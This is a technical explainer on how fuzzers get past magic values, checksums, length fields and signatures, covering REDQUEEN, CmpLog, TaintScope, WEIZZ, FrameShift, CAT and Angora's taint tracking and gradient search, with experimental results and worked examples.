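For a more realistic test, Aschermann and colleagues chose eight programs from GNU binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled code. They ran REDQUEEN five times for ten hours on each program, starting from a single seed of printable characters. They compared it with the symbolic executor KLEE and five other fuzzers, including AFL with laf-intel and AFLFast, a version of AFL that chooses seeds differently. REDQUEEN had the highest median coverage on all eight programs. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but its leads over laf-intel on objdump and over AFLFast on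 the assembler could easily have been due to chance.

The other fuzzers did worse on ar, which handles archive files, partly because of one magic value. The program uses the C function strncmp to check whether a file begins with "!<thin>" or a similar string, and laf-intel did not split calls to that function at the time. AFL++'s version of laf-intel now splits them.

Aschermann and colleagues also counted how many inputs with new coverage each type of mutation found per minute. On ar, copying operands found 98 a minute, AFL's systematic edits found 1.7 and random "havoc" mutation found 0.5. But on cxxfilt, which decodes the names that C++ compilers give to functions, havoc was slightly faster than copying and found 4,584 such inputs in total, while copying found 309. Copying gets the fuzzer past particular comparisons so that random mutation can explore the code behind them.

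The simplest encodings were the most useful. About 90% of the paths that REDQUEEN found by copying needed at most a change in the length or byte order of a number. Numbers written as text accounted for only 1.2%, but Aschermann and colleagues strongly suspect that this encoding exposed a bug in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language. A 19-digit number in the input made the interpreter set a string's length to a negative value.

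Aschermann and colleagues compared REDQUEEN with kAFL, the fuzzer it is based on, by testing both on lodepng, a small library for reading PNG images. They ran each fuzzer 15 times for an hour. With the library's checksum checks switched off, kAFL covered far more code when it had a dictionary of PNG's magic values. REDQUEEN reached the same coverage without a dictionary, although slightly later. With the checks switched on, kAFL made little progress even with the dictionary, while REDQUEEN covered as much as before.

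REDQUEEN also found 65 new bugs in real software, 55 in 16 ordinary programs and libraries and 10 in two Linux file-system drivers. Sixteen of the bugs received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The method therefore works outside benchmarks, but it is unclear how many of these bugs another fuzzer would have missed, because Aschermann and colleagues report no competing results for most of these programs.

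### CmpLog and its costs

AFL++ and LibAFL both include adaptations of REDQUEEN's method, but these features are not always on by default, so some academic evaluations have left them out (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2025, *FrameShift*). A new fuzzer that appears to beat AFL++ at finding magic values may have been compared with AFL++ running without its best method for finding them.

AFL++ calls its version CmpLog. According to its *README.cmplog.md*, the tester compiles the target twice, once normally and once with code that logs the operands of comparisons. The fuzzer uses the logging build to find values to copy and the normal build, which is faster, for ordinary fuzzing. A tester with little time can use the logging build for both, which reduces speed by about 15%.

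AFL++'s user guide says CmpLog is usually better than laf-intel if the target does not transform the input before comparing it. It still recommends using both when many copies of the fuzzer run in parallel, with one or two copies using CmpLog and one to three using laf-intel. It also recommends that at least one of the CmpLog copies try common transformations of the operands.

CmpLog helps with some programs and slows the fuzzer down on others. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (Wiebing, Rooijakkers and Tesink, 2022) examines FuzzBench benchmark results for AFL++ with CmpLog on. On libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, AFL++ scored 4,331 for code coverage and AFL scored 98. On Bloaty, a tool for analyzing what takes up space in compiled programs, AFL++ scored 6,466 and AFL scored 8,278.

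In 24 hours of fuzzing Bloaty, AFL++ with CmpLog did not finish a single pass through its queue of seeds. A hand-tuned configuration without CmpLog finished about 31. The 15 slowest seeds took an average of 53 minutes each with CmpLog, compared with two minutes in the tuned configuration.

Wiebing and colleagues traced the problem to inputs and operands with long stretches of zeros. For each logged operand, CmpLog searches the input for places where the operand matches. The number of program executions therefore depends on the product of the number of logged operands, the number of input bytes CmpLog may change and the number of bytes that match at each position. Bloaty contains a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions and makes a very large number of comparisons.

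REDQUEEN's colorization would have broken up the rows of zeros, but CmpLog's version replaces each byte with another of the same type, and every zero becomes a one. A row of 1,000 zeros turns into a row of 1,000 ones, so a short pattern still matches almost everywhere. In one 12.6-kilobyte seed, an operand that began with 24 zero bytes caused more than 84,000 runs, and it was only one side of one logged comparison.

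Their improved version of CmpLog first checks which parts of the input change each operand and tries replacements only there. It also skips some replacements it has already tried, and requires a match in both the original and the colored input. In 12-hour trials on Bloaty, it covered 30% more code on average than the original CmpLog. But AFL++ without CmpLog covered more code than either version, partly because it completed 2.6 times as many runs per second as the improved one.

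CmpLog's contribution on libpcap is also less clear than the FuzzBench scores suggest. Wiebing and colleagues found no significant difference on libpcap between their improved version and AFL++ without CmpLog. AFL++ differs from AFL in many other ways, so the large gap between the two fuzzers may not come from CmpLog.

Ralli and Coppa's fuzzer BullsEye tests the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. They adapted CmpLog to MIPS, a type of processor that AFL++'s version of CmpLog for compiled programs did not support. BullsEye copies operands into the input and also uses them to measure how close an input is to passing a comparison. Like Steelix, it keeps an input that gets closer even if the input reaches no new code. In their tests, BullsEye reproduced all 40 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other fuzzers reproduced 35. BullsEye has several other new features,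 so the result does not show how much the operands contributed.

Comparison logging could also expose a simple backdoor. *ROSA* (2025), which describes a tool that uses AFL++ to look for backdoors, gives the example of a check that compares part of the input with the constant 0xdeadbeef. If a planted behaviour runs only when such a check succeeds, the fuzzer logs its trigger the first time it traces the comparison.

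### When the operand does not appear in the input

Copying fails if the program transforms the input in a way the encodings do not cover. Aschermann and colleagues give compression as an example. A PNG file stores its pixels in compressed form, so a value that the program compares after decompression does not occur in the file. Copying also fails when a program uses a string from the input to look up a number in a table and later compares only the number. The researchers believe concolic execution would struggle with both cases too.

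A missing encoding is easier to fix. REDQUEEN doesn't support base64, which represents arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but Aschermann and colleagues write that they could easily add it. However, each added encoding gives the fuzzer more candidates to test. When CmpLog allows for transformations, it can no longer require the operand to match the input before trying a replacement, so it needs more runs.

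Some conditions require several parts of the input to change together. Green and colleagues describe messages to a TPM, a security chip, that contain three nested size fields. If a mutation makes the data longer, all three may have to change for the program to accept the message. They ran five fuzzers, including AFL++ and LibAFL, ten times each for 48 hours, starting from one valid message. None found a message with a new size that passed all three checks.

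One likely reason is that the fuzzer traces comparisons only for inputs it has kept. A message with one extra byte usually fails the first size check and reaches no new code, so the fuzzer discards it before it can correct the size. FrameShift changes a possible size field, then looks for a place where inserting a matching number of bytes restores the lost coverage. With FrameShift added, AFL++ found 14 messages with new sizes that passed all three checks, and LibAFL found eight.

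Neither splitting nor copying works on hashes. The toy parser reaches region B only if 16 input bytes have a particular SHA-256 hash. The trace shows the hash of the current bytes and the stored hash, but neither occurs in the file, so the fuzzer has nothing to replace. Treating a partial match as progress does not help either, because changing one input byte changes the whole hash. For this reason, Steelix ignores comparisons of function return values.

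Even simple arithmetic can hide the connection, as in Region A, where the guard is 3x + y = 1000. If x is 100 and y is 200, the trace contains 500 and 1000, but 500 is not in the file. Copying 1000 over x or y would not reliably work, because the right value for each depends on the other. The fuzzer has to find out how changes to x and y affect the sum.

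## How can a fuzzer test code that sits behind a checksum?

A program that verifies a checksum has to compute the correct value, so a fuzzer can read that value from the failed comparison and write it into the file. But tracing comparisons after every mutation would be far too slow. REDQUEEN traces only the inputs it has kept, and it would normally discard a file with a wrong checksum before tracing it.

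Most tools therefore disable the check, fuzz the code behind it, and repair the checksum only in interesting inputs. In the toy parser, disabling the check cuts the search for region A from 890 years to seven seconds. Only the file that reaches region A then needs a correct checksum in bytes 4 to 7.

### Switching the check off by hand

A tester with the source code can leave the check out of the build used for fuzzing:

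```
#ifndef FUZZING
if bytes[4..7] != CRC32(bytes[8..31]): quit
#endif
```

The compiler skips the middle line whenever the tester defines the name FUZZING. This change takes minutes to make and works with any fuzzer. *TaintScope* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2010) advises developers to disable even digital signature checks during testing, because the code behind them may contain vulnerabilities.

The drawback is that the fuzzer now tests a different program from the one users run. If a file crashes the fuzzing build, the released parser will probably reject it because its checksum is wrong. The tester has to correct the checksum and run the file on the released parser to check whether the bug is real. The fuzzer also no longer tests the checksum code. When Aschermann and colleagues fuzzed the image library lodepng, REDQUEEN covered slightly more code with the checks in place than without them,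 because the checksum calculation then ran.

A tester can also remove a check that later code relies on to keep out dangerous values, and the fuzzer will then report crashes that cannot happen in the real program. If the fuzzing build reaches users by mistake, it will accept damaged files.

Without source code, the tester has to find the right conditional jump, the machine instruction behind an "if", and change it in the compiled program. Wang and colleagues call this a classical technique of software cracking. Flayer, a tool that Will Drewry and Tavis Ormandy published in 2007, can change such jumps while the program runs. But according to Aschermann and colleagues, the user has to list the jumps and, after fuzzing, repair the input. Flayer's taint tracking records only whether data came from the input, so it cannot show which input bytes a jump depends on.

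### Finding the check automatically

TaintScope gives every input byte its own label, runs the program on a valid file, and looks for conditional jumps that depend on more than 16 input bytes, a threshold Wang and colleagues chose from experience. In the toy parser, TaintScope would select the checksum comparison because it depends on 28 bytes: the four bytes of the stored checksum and the 24 bytes it covers. It would not select the check for "DEMO", which depends on only four bytes.

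TaintScope then runs the program on several valid files and slightly more than ten damaged ones. It keeps only the jumps that go one way for every valid file and the other way for every damaged file. This second step is necessary because compression makes many unrelated jumps depend on a large part of the file. The first step found 5,805 candidates when Adobe Acrobat read PNG images and 830 in Google's image viewer Picasa, and the second step narrowed each set to one.

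Wang and colleagues tested this method on eight programs that used six file formats. It ended with one jump for each program, except for the network tools tcpdump and Snort, which had two, one for the IP header checksum and one for the data packet checksum. Manual inspection confirmed that all of these were real checksum checks. But in Acrobat, TaintScope missed a second checksum, which protects the image data inside the PNG file. Acrobat quit as soon as the outer checksum failed, so it never checked the inner one in the damaged files.

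REDQUEEN looks for checksum tests without taint tracking, by comparing the operands logged for the randomized copies of each seed. A comparison is probably a checksum test if one operand always occurs in the file, the other changes when the file's contents change, and neither is a constant built into the instruction.

*WEIZZ* (Fioraldi, D'Elia and Coppa, 2020) finds the check by flipping each bit of the input in turn and recording which operands change. In the toy parser, a flip in bytes 4 to 7 changes the stored checksum, and a flip in bytes 8 to 31 changes the computed one. WEIZZ marks a comparison as a likely checksum test if one operand occurs in the file and is at least two bytes long, the other is computed from the input, and the two depend on entirely different bytes. Flipping every bit takes eight runs per byte, or 256 for the toy file and about 24,000 for a three-kilobyte file. Fioraldi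 and colleagues did not apply this analysis to files larger than three kilobytes in their experiments.

T-Fuzz, which Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer published in 2018, targets other checks as well as checksums. Fioraldi and colleagues describe it as disabling any check that is hard for the fuzzer to pass but not essential to the program's work. A check for a magic value is a good candidate because the parser can usually process the rest of the file without it, whereas the program may need a check on a field's length to avoid reading past the end of the data.

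### Repairing the file

TaintScope repairs a file with a constraint solver. If the solver had to treat the whole file as unknown, it would have to reason through the entire checksum algorithm, which is impractical for complicated ones such as MD5. TaintScope treats only the stored checksum as unknown and leaves all other bytes fixed. Let D be the protected data, C the bytes in the checksum field, and T the conversion that the program applies to them. The condition

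Checksum(D) = T(C)

then becomes

c = T(C),

where c is a number that the program computes during the run. The solver only has to reverse the conversion. In a tar archive, for example, the checksum is stored as an octal number, so the solver has to find the octal digits for c. The checksum algorithm no longer matters, provided that the expected value is in the file and not fixed in the program.

To test the repair, Wang and colleagues damaged the checksum fields of four valid files, and TaintScope restored the original bytes in all four. Each repair took between four and a half and ten minutes. TaintScope therefore repairs only files that have already crashed the modified program, then checks whether the repaired files also crash the original program.

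REDQUEEN and WEIZZ overwrite the stored checksum with the computed one, the same way they fill in magic values. This is fast enough to repair ordinary seeds as well as crashing inputs, but it works only if the fuzzer supports the encoding the file uses for the number. REDQUEEN's standard encodings include decimal text but not octal, so a tester would have to add an octal encoding for tar archives.

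| Tool | How it finds the check | How it disables the check | How it repairs the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flayer | The user lists the jumps | Changes the jumps | The user repairs it after fuzzing |
| TaintScope | Taint tracking, then valid and damaged files | Forces the jump to go the way valid files take it | A solver repairs crashing files |
| T-Fuzz | Automatic search for non-essential checks that block the fuzzer | Transforms the program | Symbolic execution or manual analysis for crashing files |
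| REDQUEEN | Operands from randomized copies of the seed | Replaces the comparison with one that always succeeds | Copies the operand before keeping a new seed |
| WEIZZ | Operands that change when it flips single bits | Makes the comparison always succeed | Copies the operand, at once for crashes and later for other inputs |

TaintScope found 27 previously unknown vulnerabilities in programs such as Acrobat, Picasa and Microsoft Paint. Wang and colleagues credit checksum handling for 12 of them, in seven software packages. The other 15 did not require it. TaintScope also tracks which bytes affect risky operations, such as requests for memory, and sets those bytes to extreme values. In the images Wang and colleagues examined, which were up to about 7,500 bytes long, at most 43 bytes affected the size of a memory request. Changing only those bytes makes the search much smaller, even when there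 is no checksum.

One of the 12 bugs was in wxWidgets, a library for building graphical programs. When it loads a PNG image, it requests memory for each row of pixels. If a request fails, it releases the rows it has already received, then releases them again in its error handler. This may let an attacker run code. TaintScope triggered the bug by setting the image's width to an extreme value. A checksum protects the width, so Wang and colleagues believe random mutation could not have found it.

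### Nested checksums

Some files contain one checksum inside the data that another protects. Aschermann and colleagues give this example, in which each stored sum is eight bytes long:

```
if bytes[0..7] == sum(bytes[8..end]):
    if bytes[8..15] == sum(bytes[16..end]):
        if bytes[16] == 'R' and bytes[17] == 'Q': bug()
```

REDQUEEN disables both sum checks and finds the 18-byte input "01234567abcdefghRQ", which reaches the bug in the modified program. The character codes for "R" and "Q" are 82 and 81, so the inner sum should be 163. The codes for "a" to "h" add up to 804, so the outer sum is currently 804 + 163 = 967.

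REDQUEEN has to repair the inner sum first, then run the program again to get the new outer value. If it wrote both values into the file at once, the outer one would be wrong, because replacing "abcdefgh" with the number 163 changes the bytes that the outer sum covers. The number 163 fits in a single byte and the other seven bytes are zero, so the outer sum falls to 163 + 163 = 326.

| Stage | Stored outer value | Correct outer sum | Stored inner value | Correct inner sum |
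|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fuzzing | "01234567" | 967 | "abcdefgh" | 163 |
| After the inner repair | "01234567" | 326 | 163 | 163 |
| After the outer repair | 326 | 326 | 163 | 163 |

REDQUEEN cannot determine in advance which checksum is the inner one. It starts by repairing the checksum compared last in the run, because programs usually check the outer checksum first. It also records which comparisons each repair affects. If the file still fails, REDQUEEN uses this record to find an order in which no repair invalidates an earlier one, and tries again. Aschermann and colleagues never needed the second attempt in their experiments, but they caution that starting from the last comparison will not always work.

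PNG files have nested checksums. Each block has a CRC-32 checksum, and the compressed pixel data inside the image blocks has its own Adler-32 checksum. WEIZZ repairs nested checksums from the inside out too, using the dependencies it recorded when it flipped the bits.

### When the program needs the disabled check

A comparison can look like a checksum test but actually protect memory. Suppose an image file stores a width, a height and the total number of pixels. The program checks that the total equals width × height, reserves memory for the stored total, and writes width × height pixels. A fuzzer could misclassify this check as a checksum test because one operand comes directly from the file and the other is computed from different bytes.

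A file might declare a total of 10 pixels but a width and height of 100 each. With the check disabled, the program would reserve space for 10 pixels, write 10,000 and probably crash. The crash is a false positive, because the unmodified program would reject the file. If the fuzzer corrects the total to 10,000, the program reserves enough memory and does not crash.

TaintScope removes such false crashes at the end, when it runs the repaired file on the original program. By then it may have spent a lot of time exploring behaviour that cannot occur. T-Fuzz has the same problem, according to Aschermann and colleagues. It starts a new fuzzing process for each hard-to-reach part of the code and does not remove false positives during fuzzing, so the number of processes exploring impossible behaviour can keep growing.

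Aschermann and colleagues use this to explain why REDQUEEN did better than T-Fuzz on the LAVA-M benchmark. T-Fuzz found 26 of 28 listed bugs in uniq, 43 of 44 in base64 and 49 of 57 in md5sum, but only 63 of 2,136 in who, where REDQUEEN found 2,134. The explanation is plausible, but they could not test it directly because T-Fuzz was not yet available.

The difference was smaller on the programs from DARPA's hacking contest. T-Fuzz found 29 crashes in six hours. Aschermann and colleagues compare this with the 40 programs REDQUEEN crashed in total, but it crashed only 31 before they added mutations for text.

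REDQUEEN tests every repaired input on the unmodified program and adds it to its queue if it still reaches new code. If REDQUEEN cannot repair one of the comparisons, it discards the input and restores that check for future runs. All the seeds in its queue therefore work on the unmodified program, and other fuzzers can use them too. Aschermann and colleagues typically saw REDQUEEN disable fewer than five comparisons in a program.

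WEIZZ instead runs the input with the check disabled and records the coverage, then repairs the checksum, restores the check and runs the program again. If the coverage changes, the check was not one that WEIZZ could satisfy by repairing a checksum, so it stops disabling that check. If several disabled checks remain without an obvious checksum field, WEIZZ tests them one at a time to find any that change the program's path.

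### How much checksum repair helps

Fioraldi and colleagues compared WEIZZ with AFL, AFL++ and Eclipser, a fuzzer that works out simple relations between input bytes and branches. They ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours on eight programs. On five of them, WEIZZ covered clearly more code than the best competitor, with leads of 80% on the PNG library libpng, 75% on readelf, 20% on objdump, 17% on tcpdump and 8% on the audio decoder oggdec. On the other three, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best competitor.

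Libpng, tcpdump and oggdec all process formats with checksums that only WEIZZ could repair. But readelf and objdump, which read compiled programs, also showed large gains, which Fioraldi and colleagues suggest may come from operand copying. WEIZZ's third advantage is that it uses the recorded comparisons to guess where fields and larger blocks begin and end, so it can copy, delete or exchange whole blocks.

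Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of checksum repair. Fioraldi and colleagues compared the full version of WEIZZ with one that had operand copying and checksum repair switched off and a dictionary of magic values instead. After five hours on libpng, the full version had covered 32% more code. The dictionary makes up for some of the missing operand copying, so much of this difference probably comes from checksum repair, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

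In 36-hour runs, WEIZZ also found 16 new bugs in nine programs and libraries. Fioraldi and colleagues describe two of them in detail, and neither depended on a checksum. One was in the printing system CUPS, where WEIZZ copied the name of a web request field from a comparison into the input and later duplicated the field. The other was in a library for reading CD images, where WEIZZ gradually turned a file from one format into another, which a different part of the library handled incorrectly.

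### Lengths and offsets

A length field resembles a checksum because its correct value depends on the rest of the file. But disabling a length check is dangerous, and copying in the expected value does not always help. If the fuzzer adds five bytes to a block and then restores the old length, the program may ignore the new bytes or read them as the start of the next block. The fuzzer has to update the length to match the data, and do the same for offsets, which give positions in the file.

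FrameShift, the tool that Green and colleagues tested on messages to a TPM security chip, finds these fields without logging comparisons. Their example message is 49 bytes long and ends with 20 bytes of text. It has separate fields for the total length (49), the length of the authorization data (9) and the length of the text (20).

FrameShift checks every position in the message for a possible number of one, two, four or eight bytes, in both byte orders. It ignores numbers larger than the message's size in bytes. If it adds 255 to the number that stores the total length, the program rejects the message and coverage falls. FrameShift then inserts 255 bytes at the end of the 49-byte message, and most of the lost coverage returns. This suggests that the number is a length and shows which bytes that length includes.

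FrameShift has to find the total length before the other two, because the program checks the total first and rejects a message with extra text unless the total is also correct. Once FrameShift has found the total, it keeps that field updated while it searches for the next one. During ordinary fuzzing, it corrects all the lengths and offsets it has found after each group of mutations. If the file also has a checksum that covers a length field, the fuzzer has to correct the length before the checksum.

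To save time, FrameShift tries inserting bytes at only a few places. It measures the suspected length from the start of the file, the start and end of the field, and positions connected with fields it has already found. It treats a drop of more than 5% in coverage as a sign of damage and accepts an insertion if it restores at least 20% of the lost coverage. In one PNG file, it found nine fields in 313 milliseconds and 4,705 runs. It missed the lengths of three blocks, but the library accepts only one length for these blocks, so changing them would not have produced a valid file.

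Green and colleagues added FrameShift to AFL++ and LibAFL and tested both on 16 programs, using either an empty set of seeds or a single good seed. They ran each combination of program and seed set ten times for 48 hours. FrameShift raised coverage by 6% on average. With AFL++, coverage rose significantly in 15 of the 32 combinations and fell significantly in six. With LibAFL, there were six gains and four losses.

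The losses came mainly from programs where the fuzzer collected tens of thousands of seeds, because FrameShift has to analyze each one. FrameShift also found no fields in two audio and video formats designed for unreliable connections. These formats contain markers that let a decoder recover when data is missing or misplaced, so changing a length did not reduce coverage enough for FrameShift to detect the field.

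### Signing the file again

A fuzzer cannot repair a digital signature by copying an operand, because the program has only the public key and never computes the correct signature. TaintScope can bypass a signature check, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot produce a valid signature for the resulting file. A tester who holds the private key can re-sign each mutated file. Testers can often arrange this by creating a new key pair and configuring the program to trust it.

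Schulmann and Vogel (2026), in *Batch Me If You Can*, use re-signing to test software for the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets holders of internet addresses publish signed statements about which networks may announce routes to those addresses. Programs called validators download the statements, check them and pass the results to routers.

One such statement contains at least 51 values, and at least 16 of them depend on other values in the same or other files. It also has two signatures. A one-off key signs the statement itself, and the authority responsible for the addresses signs a certificate containing the matching public key. The authority also publishes a signed list with a hash of every file it has issued.

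This is another nested case. If the fuzzer changes the statement, it has to sign the new contents. If it uses a new one-off key, it also has to put the public key into the certificate and sign the certificate with the authority's key. It then has to hash the finished file, enter the new hash in the authority's list and sign the list again. Missing any step can make the validator reject the file before running the code being tested.

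But automatic repair can also undo the mutation. For example, a harness that always writes a correct signature will overwrite a malformed one that the fuzzer inserted to test the validator. Schulmann and Vogel note that general-purpose fuzzers do not record which bytes they changed deliberately, so a repair tool cannot distinguish those changes from errors it should fix. Their fuzzer, CAT, turns each file into a tree with a label for every field. It can mutate the tree, correct the fields that depend on the change and sign the result. Its own encoder can also write files whose structure is deliberately broken.

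This preparation is slow, so CAT puts many mutated files into one test repository and has the validator check them together. Normally a fuzzer could not tell which file in a batch had reached new code, but CAT identifies it by watching certain function calls, with more than 99% accuracy. Testing in batches gave 66 times the throughput of testing one file at a time.

Schulmann and Vogel ran 300 million tests on the five major RPKI validators and found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a buffer overflow that they used to take control of the machine running the validator. They had also adapted the fuzzer libFuzzer to one validator, Routinator, and placed the files it mutated inside a valid repository, but three eight-hour runs found no new vulnerabilities. CAT differs from that setup in its mutations, batching and repairs, so the comparison does not show how much re-signing contributed.

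Bugs found with test keys can still matter in practice. An outsider cannot sign a malicious file in another authority's name, but RPKI has many authorities with their own valid keys. Validators download files from all of them. If one authority is malicious or an attacker steals its key, malicious files signed with that key can reach the code behind the signature check.

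## When do taint tracking and gradient search solve a branch condition?

To enter region A of the toy parser, a fuzzer must satisfy 3x + y = 1000, which it cannot do by copying operands. It can solve this condition if it knows which input bytes affect the comparison and whether changing them brings the two sides closer together. Taint tracking finds the bytes, and gradient search measures how changing them affects the difference between the two sides, then makes changes that reduce it.

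### Following bytes through the program

A taint tracker labels each input byte with its position in the file. When the program copies a value, the tracker copies its label too, and when the program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. In the toy parser, x has the label 8 and y has the labels 9 and 10, so 3x + y has all three. When the program compares this sum with 1000, the labels show that the other 29 bytes don't affect the comparison.

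This helps most in long files. If a fuzzer changed one random byte of a 1,000-byte file in each run, it would change one of these three bytes about once in 333 runs. Most conditions also depend on only a few bytes. In *SYNFUZZ*, Han, Rahman and colleagues (2019) found that 90% of the branch conditions in their tests involved fewer than five.

Taint tracking slows the program down because every operation on labelled data needs a second operation on the labels. It can also take a lot of memory. The simplest label has one bit for each byte of the file, so a one-megabyte file would need 125 kilobytes for every labelled value. To save memory, Angora (Chen and Chen, 2018), a fuzzer built around taint tracking and gradient search, stores each distinct set of byte positions once and labels values with the set's number.

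Angora also avoids taint tracking on most runs. It compiles the program twice, with and without tracking, and runs the slower tracking build only once for each input it keeps. It then runs all mutations of that input on the faster build. In Chen and Chen's tests, Angora ran between 1% and 37% fewer inputs per second than AFL.

Taint trackers can also miss a dependency. Here, byte 8 determines the value of k:

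```
k = 0
if byte[8] == 77: k = 1
if k == 1: ...
```

But k only receives the constants 0 and 1, which have no labels, so the last condition seems not to depend on the input. A tracker can fix this by giving k the label of the condition that controls it, but it then has to do the same for every variable that changes inside any branch. Chen, Liu and Chen (2019) warn in *Matryoshka* that this can add useless labels, which spread through the rest of the program. The fuzzer may then waste runs on bytes that have no real effect.

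Li, Li and colleagues (2023) say in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing with Stepwise Constraint Focusing* that both TaintScope and Angora are prone to missing dependencies and reporting false ones. Their fuzzer, CONFF, instead changes input bytes and observes the effect on the comparison. Testing every byte separately would take too long in a large file, so CONFF first changes several bytes at once, then tests single bytes only in groups that had an effect. It reproduced known vulnerabilities 23.7 times as fast as Angora on average. But CONFF targets a location the tester supplies, while Angora explores the whole program, so much of this speedup may be unrelated to taint tracking.

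### VUzzer

*VUzzer* (Rawat, Jain and colleagues, 2017) uses taint tracking to decide where to mutate, but mainly copies the new values from the program. Before fuzzing, it collects the constants from the program's comparison instructions. It then runs taint tracking on the starting inputs and on any later input that reaches new code. If a labelled byte differs from the value the program compares it with, VUzzer can overwrite the byte with that value. It can also insert the collected constants at labelled positions. If an input byte affects an index that the program uses to calculate a memory address, VUzzer tries extreme numbers such as zero, negative values and the largest integer.

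VUzzer finds magic values by comparing several valid files. Every valid file for the toy parser starts with "DEMO", so VUzzer would write those four bytes at the start of every new input. If all the initial files happen to share some other value, VUzzer may wrongly treat it as a magic value, so Rawat and colleagues recommend using a varied set of files.

VUzzer also favours inputs that reach deeply nested code. It estimates the chance of reaching each block by treating every branch as equally likely to go either way, and gives unlikely blocks more weight. It gives negative weights to blocks that random files always reach and valid files never reach, because these blocks probably handle errors.

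Rawat and colleagues ran VUzzer on 63 programs from DARPA's hacking contest for up to six hours each. It crashed 29, while a version of AFL that used the same recording tool crashed 23. Only 13 programs crashed under both, so VUzzer missed ten that AFL crashed. The researchers also ran both tools on six ordinary Linux programs for up to 24 hours. On the audio player mpg321, VUzzer recorded 337 distinct crashes from about 23,600 inputs, and AFL recorded 19 from 883,000. On djpeg, which decompresses JPEG images, VUzzer found no crashes in 90,000 inputs but found an endless loop that used up the memory. AFL found nothing in 35.9 million inputs.

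The crash counts are higher than the number of bugs. VUzzer treats two crashes as distinct if the program took different steps just before them, so one bug can be counted as many crashes. Rawat and colleagues list only two mpg321 bugs among those they had analyzed.

VUzzer's copying works for magic values but not for region A, which needs a particular combination of x and y. Taint tracking would lead VUzzer to the right three bytes, but VUzzer would still have to guess their values. Even if it changed only those bytes, guessing would take 65,536 runs on average.

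### Turning a branch into a distance

Angora replaces this guessing with a search. It turns each condition into a numeric distance that shrinks as the input gets closer to satisfying the condition.

| Condition | Distance | Satisfied when the distance is |
|---|---|---|
| a < b | a − b | below 0 |
| a ≤ b | a − b | 0 or below |
| a = b | absolute value of a − b | 0 |
| a ≠ b | minus the absolute value of a − b | below 0 |

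For region A, the distance is |3x + y − 1000|. Angora finds it without this formula by running the program, recording the two operands and subtracting one from the other, so the calculation that produced them can be arbitrarily complicated.

To take a new branch, Angora starts from an input that reached the condition but went the other way. It adds one to a single number in the input, runs the program again and records how much the distance changes, which is the slope for that number. Once it has the slope for every number that affects the condition, it changes all these numbers at once, each in the direction that reduces the distance, with larger changes where the slope is steeper. It then measures the slopes again. This is gradient descent, which developers also use to train neural networks.

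Angora treats y as one number because taint tracking shows that the program always reads bytes 9 and 10 together. If Angora added one to each byte separately, changing the high byte would raise y by 256, and the measured slope could be badly wrong.

Suppose x is 10, y is 400, and the fuzzer has disabled the checksum test. The sum 3x + y is 430, so the distance is 570. Raising x to 11 reduces the distance to 567, a slope of −3. Raising y to 401 reduces it to 569, a slope of −1. The fuzzer multiplies each slope by a step size, here 16, and subtracts the result from the corresponding variable, so x rises by 48 and y by 16. The table shows the rest of the search if the fuzzer halves the step size whenever a move fails to reduce the distance.

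| Move | x | y | 3x + y | Distance | Slope for x | Slope for y | Next step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 400 | 430 | 570 | −3 | −1 | 16 |
| 1 | 58 | 416 | 590 | 410 | −3 | −1 | 16 |
| 2 | 106 | 432 | 750 | 250 | −3 | −1 | 16 |
| 3 | 154 | 448 | 910 | 90 | −3 | −1 | 16 |
| 4 | 202 | 464 | 1070 | 70 | +3 | +1 | 8 |
| 5 | 178 | 456 | 990 | 10 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 181 | 457 | 1000 | 0 | | | |

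The fourth move overshoots, so the slopes change sign and the fuzzer reverses direction. The search takes 23 runs in total, including those that measure the slopes and those that test moves the fuzzer rejects.

With the checksum test switched on, Angora's search could not start, because any change to x or y makes the stored checksum wrong, which stops the program from reaching the comparison. When adding one to a number has this effect, Angora tries subtracting one, and if that fails too, it sets the slope to zero. Both slopes would therefore be zero, and Angora would have no direction to follow.

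### How well Angora performed

Chen and Chen compared Angora with AFL on eight open-source programs. They ran each fuzzer five times for five hours on one processor core and averaged the results. Angora covered more lines and branches than AFL in all eight programs. The increase in lines covered ranged from 2% on djpeg to 127% on jhead, which reads the information cameras store in JPEG files. Angora found 175 distinct crashes and AFL found 41. In three of the programs, neither found any.

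These results measure all of Angora's features together. One feature counts a branch as new if the program reaches it through a different chain of function calls. On the program `file`, which identifies file types, Angora found six crashes with this feature and none without it.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of gradient descent. Chen and Chen gave Angora the inputs AFL had collected and ran it for two hours with each of three methods: random mutation, random mutation plus VUzzer's copying of magic values, and gradient descent. The table shows the percentage of conditions each method solved, starting with the program where gradient descent had the largest lead over copying.

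| Program | Gradient descent | Copying and random | Lead in percentage points | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xmlwf | 97.0 | 81.4 | 15.6 | 77.4 |
| nm | 80.2 | 66.4 | 13.8 | 57.5 |
| file | 87.1 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 63.5 |
| jhead | 97.6 | 87.1 | 10.5 | 86.9 |
| djpeg | 78.3 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 66.1 |
| size | 54.3 | 52.4 | 1.9 | 44.1 |
| objdump | 56.3 | 54.9 | 1.4 | 47.0 |
| readpng | 24.5 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 19.9 |

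Gradient descent did best on every program, but its lead over copying ranged from 15.6 percentage points on xmlwf, which checks XML files, to less than one point on readpng, which reads PNG images. Gradient descent left three quarters of readpng's conditions unsolved.

### When solving one condition breaks another

Many of the conditions that Angora fails to solve are nested, which means that the program reaches them only if earlier conditions hold. Chen, Liu and Chen give an example much like this one:

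```
if x < 2:
    if x + y < 3:
        if z == 1111:
            if y > 1: target()
```

Suppose x and y are both 1 and z is 1111. The program reaches the last condition but fails it. Only y affects that comparison, so Angora changes only y. Setting y to 2 would satisfy the last condition, but x + y would then be 3, and the program would not reach that condition. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 2, which requires changing x as well.

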